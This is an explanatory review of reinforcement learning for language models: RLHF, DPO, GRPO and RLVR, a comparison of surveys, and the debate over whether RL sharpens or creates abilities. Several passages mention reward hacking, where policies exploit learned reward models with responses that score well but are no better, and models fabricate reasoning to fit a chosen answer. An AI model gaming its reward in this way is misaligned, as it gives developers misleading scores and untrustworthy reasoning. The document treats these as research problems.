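# Reinforcement learning for language models: what the surveys of alignment and reasoning cover, and what changes for interactive multimodal agents

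## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token. This stage, called pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge, but the resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another one, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training text mostly came in lists.

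Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a language model useful. The simplest part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write good responses to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most of the literature concerns three methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a model of what people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human preferences without a scoring model, and strictly speaking it is not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scores come from a program that checks the answer.

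For language models, all three were developed around a system that reads one prompt and writes one response. Developers now also train models to search the web, run programs and operate computer screens. *LoongSage* (2026), a paper on training software for such models, describes the field as moving toward multi-turn tasks with external environments. How well the older methods fit these tasks depends on the assumptions in the details of their formulas.

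### Policy, reward and advantage

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and the environment is whatever those actions affect. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and ends up in a new state. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase total reward.

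Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) map these terms onto a language model in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is usually the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the choice of token determines it completely, whereas in chess the next state also depends on the opponent's move. The reward normally arrives once, for the whole response. This arrangement can be called static generation, in which the model gets one prompt and writes one response, and nothing outside the model changes in between.

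Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, give two reasons for going beyond imitation. First, matching a reference text token by token only indirectly trains qualities of the whole response, such as helpfulness or correctness. Second, imitation trains the model to continue other people's text, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead scores complete responses that the model wrote itself.

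There is a technical obstacle. Neural networks learn by gradients, that is, by working out how a small change in each weight would change the score, and a human verdict or a pass mark from a test program has no gradient to follow. The policy gradient gets round this by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;A_t\Big]$$

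Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $J$ is the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Training therefore samples some responses and makes the tokens in the better ones more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely, in proportion to how much better or worse the responses were.

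The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, write it as the reward that followed minus a baseline. Suppose the policy's responses to some prompt score 5 on average. A response that scores 7 has an advantage of +2, so training raises the probability of its tokens; one that scores 4 has an advantage of −1, so training lowers them. Without the baseline, training would also raise the probability of the response that scored 4, though by less. A baseline that depends only on the state does not bias the gradient, so the two versions agree over enough samples, but the version without it is much noisier. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they get a good baseline without much computation.

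Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it can lower the probability of a response. Lambert points out in *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides on post-training, that the two updates share the same core term. But SFT only raises the probability of its targets, so it cannot learn from the model's own bad attempts.

### RLHF: learning from comparisons

Researchers first developed RLHF in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent acts over many steps. Its best-known use on language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes the process in three steps, which became the standard account of the method.

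First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Some of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, and the contractors wrote the rest. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.

For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A single ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They built it from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts tokens.

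To get from "this one is better" to a number, RLHF borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

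The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

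These scores are a rough guide. Labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the second group's choices 69.6% of the time. The team says the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

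In the last step the policy trains to score well, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over many responses written by the current policy. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

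The penalty for moving away from the starting model is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can find strange responses that the reward model happens to score highly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the responses don't improve. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

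The team optimised the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the final score from each unfinished response. This estimate is the baseline, so a token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. PPO can then make several updates from the same batch. This saves computation but is risky, because the batch becomes less representative of the policy as the policy changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the response was written, and clips that ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With this range, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the batch no longer pushes its probability higher.

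Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment", after the slot machine on which a player pulls a lever once and either gets paid or doesn't. The environment presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward, and ends the episode. It no longer has the many steps of the earlier work on robots and Atari games, which matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use this method on agents.

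Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Labelers who had produced none of the training data showed much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. Scores on several public language benchmarks dropped, but the team recovered most of the drop by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back into the training.

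### DPO: the same preferences without a reward model

RLHF with PPO keeps four large networks in play (policy, reference, reward model, value model) and has to generate text throughout training. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective with two networks and a fixed set of preference pairs. They used a known result about the objective above: for any reward function, the best policy has an exact formula in terms of the reward and the reference policy. Read in the other direction, the formula turns any policy into a statement about rewards. They put that statement into the Bradley-Terry model in place of $r$. The statement includes one term that is expensive to estimate, but that term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and because Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two scores, it cancels.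 What comes out is a loss, a quantity for training to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The ratio $\rho$ is a response's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the reference, so $\log \rho$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. $\beta \log \rho$ acts as the response's implicit reward. As in Bradley-Terry, applying $\sigma$ to the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's gives the probability that these rewards assign to the labeler's choice. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the probability is high.

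At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then 0.139, the implied probability of the human choice is 53.5%, and the loss is 0.626. A small $\beta$ thus lets the policy move far from the reference before the loss on the pair gets close to zero. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

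In each update, DPO gives a large weight to pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks the wrong way round, and little weight to pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO with the weighting did as well as or better than PPO on three static generation tasks: sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

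DPO spread quickly because it took few resources. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* is a 2026 conversation between Nathan Lambert and Timbers, who worked together on open models at the research institute Ai2. It traces DPO's use through Meta's Llama 3 in July 2024 and Ai2's Tülu 3 that November, and describes the method fading from the leading recipes after January 2025, although Ai2's OLMo 3 still used it late that year. Lambert guesses that more refined pipelines leave less for DPO to correct. Timbers is less sure that careful comparisons drove the change and suspects that fashion played a part.

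### RLVR and the group advantage

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used for tasks whose results can be checked directly, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward, so there is no need to model human preferences. Tülu 3 introduced the name, though developers were already using much the same method.

The algorithm most closely associated with RLVR is older than the name. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published in February of that year by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a way to get rid of PPO's value model. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job, since it must predict a final score from every intermediate token when only the last token ever receives one. GRPO gets its baseline by brute sampling. The policy writes a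 group of $G$ answers to the same question, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipped ratio. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss.

Take eight answers to one problem, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets $(1-0.25)/0.433$, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer gets $(0-0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage, good steps and bad steps alike. The same arithmetic gives other values as the problem gets easier or harder for the policy:

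| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure on an easy problem gets an equally large negative one. If all eight answers get the same reward, none is better or worse than the others, so every advantage is zero.

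GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas that work well together. *DeepSeekMath* mostly ran GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers per question, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In a small experiment on whether fresh samples matter, it also fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled from the starting model in one run and from the latest version of the model in the other. The two runs performed similarly early on, but training on fresh answers later did clearly better. DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it lacks this benefit.

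Checkable rewards became central to the field in January 2025 with DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team trained a base model with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic, without any SFT first. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy part checked whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and the format part required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither part assessed the quality of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses also grew much longer as it began checking and revising its own work.

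The DeepSeek team did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the released model, R1, was trained in four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, another round of SFT, and a final round of reinforcement learning that added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs judged by another DeepSeek model instead of people. The final round used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. RLVR thus supplemented RLHF but did not replace it, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small agentic model, still lists reward models, verifiers and task success as training signals.

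RLVR projects have often weakened or dropped the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* kept a weak one, with $\beta$ at 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and reset the reference policy to the latest policy every 400 steps. Many later projects set $\beta$ to zero, and Lambert lists Magistral, DAPO and GLM-5 among them. Lambert broadly accepts the usual justification that a correct answer is correct however far the policy has moved, so there is no flawed reward model to protect against. This argument depends on the checker being accurate.

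### From responses to trajectories

By 2026 many developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain, with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merging the specialists by on-policy distillation. In this method, a single final model writes its own outputs and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging only two, an agentic expert and an alignment expert.

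Agentic tasks involve an environment, which static generation almost entirely lacks. In work on language models, an agent is a model whose outputs change something outside it and which then receives the result. For example, a model might receive a bug report and fix the bug by running commands on a computer. The environment is what the agent acts on, in this case the computer with its files and programs. A turn is one output from the model and the environment's reply, such as a command to run the tests and the resulting error message. A trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt, from the bug report to the point where the model marks the job as finished. A GUI agent works through a graphical interface, as a person would. To book a train ticket, it receives an image of the booking page, outputs a click at a certain position, and then receives an image of the next page.

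The basic training loop is the same for interactive agents. Developers run the current policy on a task to produce trajectories (each run is a rollout), score them, and update the policy. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which builds simulated work environments for agents, uses standard GRPO and rewards each attempt by its outcome. It leaves a group out of training if every attempt in it earns the same reward. A rollout in such an environment can take many commands and replies, so a task the policy always fails can use a lot of computing without producing an update.

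## What the surveys of RLHF, DPO and reasoning cover

Before 2025, surveys of reinforcement learning for language models mostly covered alignment, which in this literature means getting a model to follow instructions and behave as people want. Their main subjects were RLHF and DPO. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, surveys shifted to reasoning and RLVR, and one team rewrote an older survey to reflect the change.

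### Surveys of alignment

The simplest way to divide the methods is by whether they train a separate reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does. RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) train one, but DPO doesn't. In RLAIF, a language model chooses the better response in each pair, instead of human labellers. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey centred on reasoning models, presents RLAIF as a way to save the time and cost of human labelling. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that a summarisation model trained on AI feedback beat one trained on human feedback in 53% of comparisons, a difference small enough that, at least for summarisation, the choice between them is mostly a matter of cost.

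*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) began in July 2024 as a review of alignment techniques and has since been retitled and rewritten to cover a much wider subject. By May 2026 it had about 35 pages on RLVR, 12 on DPO with fixed data, and six on RLHF, RLAIF and versions of DPO that collect new responses during training.

The team's main contribution is to write all these methods, and pretraining too, as a single formula, an idea that comes from *DeepSeekMath*:

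$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient with the advantage replaced by a more general number, the gradient coefficient $GC$, and averaged over the $|y|$ tokens of the response. The coefficient sets how strongly an update raises or lowers each token's probability. Methods differ in the coefficient, in where the text comes from, and in how they keep training stable, such as by clipping or adding a KL penalty.

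| Method | Source of the text | Coefficient on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of existing text | 1 |
| SFT | Selected demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model after SFT, sampled once | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Online rejection fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| RLHF | The current policy | Reward minus the KL penalty |
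| GRPO without a KL penalty | The current policy | Group advantage |

In the earlier example, where two of the eight answers are correct, rejection fine-tuning would give the correct answers a coefficient of 1 and the other six a coefficient of 0. GRPO also pushes the policy away from the wrong answers.

Two surveys deal only with DPO. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort the studies by research question. These questions include how well DPO's implicit reward generalises, how to choose $\beta$ and the reference policy, whether feedback has to come in pairs, and what changes if the model writes new responses during training. They also cover reward hacking and the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that can come with better alignment.

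Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, object that this scheme separates methods that belong together. They group methods by the part of DPO each one changes, which can be the preference data, how training uses it, the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model, or a property of the resulting model, such as a bias toward long responses.

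Some DPO variants are designed for data in which labelers disagree. Standard DPO treats all the preference pairs as if one person with consistent tastes had judged them, so where labelers disagree, the policy drifts toward the majority. MinMax-DPO first estimates what groups of preferences the data contains, then looks for the policy that performs best for its worst-served group. Another method with a similar aim is called GRPO, but it is unrelated to DeepSeek's algorithm of the same name.

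Some problems with RLHF are older than these variants. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey with later updates, lists two open ones: how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and how to keep a model safe when someone fine-tunes it afterwards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken earlier safety training. A different loss function would not solve either problem, because it would not determine what to prefer or control what happens after training.

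### When to use DPO

Xiao and colleagues give the most specific advice. They recommend DPO when computing resources are limited and the task is well defined, with a clear difference between good and bad responses. They recommend RLHF for open-ended tasks, long tasks and complex reasoning.

They argue that a separate reward model can learn general preferences, average out mistakes in the labels and score prompts unlike those in the training data, whereas DPO fits its preference pairs closely, including the mislabeled ones. RLHF also generates new responses during training, while standard DPO works from a fixed set. Finally, PPO's value model gives each token its own advantage. DPO compares whole responses, so one wrong step in a long solution counts against all the correct steps around it.

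This last point is weaker than it looks, because GRPO doesn't single out individual tokens either, yet it worked for R1's long chains of reasoning. Like PPO, GRPO trains on fresh samples, which is probably the more important difference from DPO.

Srivastava and Aggarwal are more favourable to DPO and call it an increasingly attractive choice for large-scale alignment. They cite one test on producing positive film reviews, where the reward was 0.72 for DPO and 0.53 for PPO, and another on summarising online posts, where it was −0.20 for DPO and −0.26 for PPO. They explain that PPO relies on noisy estimates, while DPO solves the optimisation problem analytically. This is only partly right, because the exact solution is a step in deriving the DPO loss, but training still fits a neural network to a limited set of pairs.

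*LLM Post-Training* (2025), however, describes PPO as well suited to text generation because it copes with noisy or partial rewards. The surveys disagree on which method handles noise better, but they mean different kinds of noise. Srivastava and Aggarwal mean noise in PPO's own estimates, while the other two surveys mean noise in the feedback. Xiao and colleagues would also choose DPO for short, well-defined tasks like the film reviews and summaries. The figures provide little evidence about long tasks or unreliable labels.

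### Surveys of reasoning

*Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the field just after the release of OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The survey divides the field into making training data, training models to reason, and using more computation when a model answers.

The process reward model is central to all three parts. It scores each intermediate step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward scores only the final result. People can label the steps, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have automated it. In one common technique, a model completes the same partial solution many times, and the latest step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. A process reward model trained on these scores can give a language model frequent rewards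 during training and guide its search through possible next steps when it is in use.

DeepSeek-R1 came out in the same month and was trained to reason without process rewards. By September 2025, Zhang and colleagues took checkable final answers as the starting point for their survey, which they organise around the training loop: reward design, policy optimisation and sampling.

On reward design, they cite "Verifier's Law", the proposition that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. For tasks that are hard to verify, such as creative writing or scientific reviews, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, often having it write a critique or work through a list of criteria before scoring. Other methods need no outside judge. In one, the policy answers a question many times and training treats the most common answer as correct. This needs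 no labels, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, training will make it more common.

Policy optimisation covers how the rewards change the model. The main division is between algorithms with a value model, such as PPO, and those without one, such as GRPO. The survey also covers ways to reuse old responses and to restrain the policy. A well-known refinement from the DAPO project widens PPO's clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.8–1.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely but useful tokens can rise faster. After ten batches that each push it to the limit, a token with a starting probability of 1% could reach about 6% with the usual range and about 12% with the wider one.

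Sampling strategies determine where computation is used. DAPO discards problems on which all the answers in a group get the same reward, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed rewards. GRESO filters out unhelpful problems before generating any answers, which made training about twice as fast overall with little loss in performance. Many projects also limit responses to about 8,000 tokens at first and later raise the limit to as much as 32,000. The short first stage teaches the model to reason concisely.

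Zhang and colleagues don't think researchers have established which refinements work. Studies disagree about whether to keep a KL penalty, whether to reward varied output directly, and how to normalise rewards, and their experimental settings differ too much for easy comparison. In one review that tested common techniques within a single framework, a simple combination beat both GRPO and DAPO in several settings.

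Two surveys from 2025 try to cover the whole field. Srivastava and Aggarwal organize theirs by technique and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, write mainly about alignment. Liu and colleagues organize theirs, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, by stage of a model's development. They describe classical alignment methods only briefly because earlier surveys had already covered them.

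The surveys of 2026 organize the field differently. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (April 2026) divides methods by where the training text comes from. On-policy methods train on text the current model generates, and off-policy methods train on text from elsewhere. This groups standard DPO with SFT as off-policy and PPO with GRPO as on-policy, whether the purpose is alignment or reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) covers what training changes inside a model.

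| Survey | Date | Scope | Main division | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | July 2024, since revised | RLHF, DPO and RLVR | Prompts, responses, gradient coefficient | One formula covers all the methods |
| Xiao and colleagues | October 2024, since revised | DPO | Research questions | DPO is cheaper, but RLHF suits open-ended and long tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | RLHF, RLAIF and DPO | With or without a reward model | The methods work well but are complex to implement |
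| Hao and colleagues | January 2025 | Reasoning | Data, training, computation in use | Automated data and process rewards let reasoning scale |
| Liu and colleagues | March 2025 | DPO | Data, learning framework, constraint, model property | DPO is a strong alternative to RLHF |
| Srivastava and Aggarwal | July 2025 | Whole field, mostly alignment | Technique | DPO is increasingly attractive for alignment |
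| Zhang and colleagues | September 2025 | Reasoning | Reward, policy optimisation, sampling | Checkable rewards scale well; RL's role is in dispute |
| Liu and colleagues | September 2025 | Whole field | Stage of development | Earlier surveys cover classical alignment well enough |
| *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* | January 2026 | How reasoning models work | Training, inference, failures | The separate roles of SFT and RL remain unclear |
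| *Large Language Model Post-Training* | April 2026 | Post-training | Off-policy or on-policy | The source of the training text is the most useful distinction |

### Rewarding steps and imitating solutions

The two reasoning surveys differ on process rewards. Hao and colleagues expect them to drive progress, while Zhang and colleagues call outcome rewards the simplest and most scalable choice for mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues accept the evidence for process rewards, including a comparison by Lightman and colleagues in which reward models trained on labeled steps clearly outperformed those trained only on final results. But human step labels cost too much, and automatic ones tend to be biased and to work poorly on new kinds of problems.

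Outcome rewards also have a weakness, because a model can settle on an answer first, invent reasoning to fit it, and still earn full reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining outcome rewards with rewards for the reasoning, for instance by using a judge model that checks both.

The surveys also discuss whether reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT. Chu and colleagues claimed that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", and some later work supports them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved a model's other abilities, while SFT on mathematics often damaged them. One likely reason is that the model trains on its own text in reinforcement learning, so each update changes it less.

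The slogan is too simple, though. Reinforcement learning cannot fix a model that has badly overfitted during SFT, and its results depend heavily on the starting model. Short worked solutions in the SFT data often harm generalisation, but long ones that include self-checking can improve it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is best to combine or alternate SFT and reinforcement learning. They cite Ma and colleagues, who found that SFT is better at introducing new knowledge and reinforcement learning is better at strengthening what the model can already do.

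### Does reinforcement learning sharpen abilities or create them?

That finding leads to the best-known dispute in the reasoning literature. On the "sharpening" view, RLVR only makes a model more likely to write correct solutions it could already write. On the "discovery" view, RLVR can teach solutions the base model would not find even in a very large number of attempts.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

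$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@$k$ for large $k$ measures roughly whether the model can solve the problem at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, the average pass@1 rises to 45% but the average pass@128 falls to 50%.

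One theoretical reason to expect this is that a correct answer earns the same reward whatever method produced it, so a policy can settle on one method and drop the rest without losing reward. SFT instead trains the model to imitate examples, and the loss is high for any example to which the model assigns a very low probability. It therefore tends to cover all the methods in its data.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on the sharpening side. For mathematics, it compares base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks once $k$, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva,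 a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model can get a right answer by luck if it makes enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning. They looked at the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The pattern was the same on code, where guessing almost never passes a full set of tests.

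Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found that changing the algorithm helped little. With each one, the trained model's accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model across the pass@k curve. So model size alone doesn't explain the limit they found with RLVR.

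But a model's average pass@256 can fall even though it has learned to solve some new problems, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). RLVR typically samples eight or 16 answers per problem. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which already gives a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it still makes the policy's attempts more alike, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

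Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between the fifth epoch and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. In another run, they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks ended above the base model's. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so every advantage on such problems would be zero. Chen and colleagues instead score a wrong answer as −1 and don't subtract a group average, so the policy is still pushed away from its failed attempts.

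This is good evidence that the usual choice of training problems causes much of the narrowing. It is weaker evidence that training produced new solutions, because the model may already have been able to find some of them, but only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

Tasks that combine several skills are another kind of test. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins problems so that the model needs the answer to one to solve the next. After training on chains of two, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% on chains of three, compared with 46.4% after ordinary training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles that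 had more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions were structured differently.

The results in *OMEGA* (2025) are less encouraging. Models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but usually failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. The difference may come from the training data, since *OMEGA* left out all problems that needed both skills, while the other two projects gave the models practice at combining steps. Reinforcement learning seems able to extend a way of combining skills that a model has practised, but there is less evidence that it can teach a model to combine skills it has only practised separately.

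*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that fits this reading. Researchers fine-tuned models on artificial arithmetic problems, using solutions that worked only forwards, only backwards, or in a mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then helped the one-method models with longer problems, but it did not teach them the other method, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards). The model with both methods did better because it learned which one to use.

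*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes a stronger case for discovery. On several programming tasks, models made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly, which the paper interprets as the discovery of a new procedure. Sharpening could produce the same pattern. If a base model succeeds once in many thousands of attempts, training has almost nothing to reinforce until the model samples a few successes, after which its success rate can rise quickly.

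The model that reinforcement learning starts from may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a model from partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's hypothesis is that sharpening happens when SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics experiments from base models without SFT. In addition, many of their base models overtook the trained ones only at a $k$ above 32.

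By late 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, but longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. GSM8K is easy by current standards, so results on these 29 problems are weak evidence about the hardest tasks.

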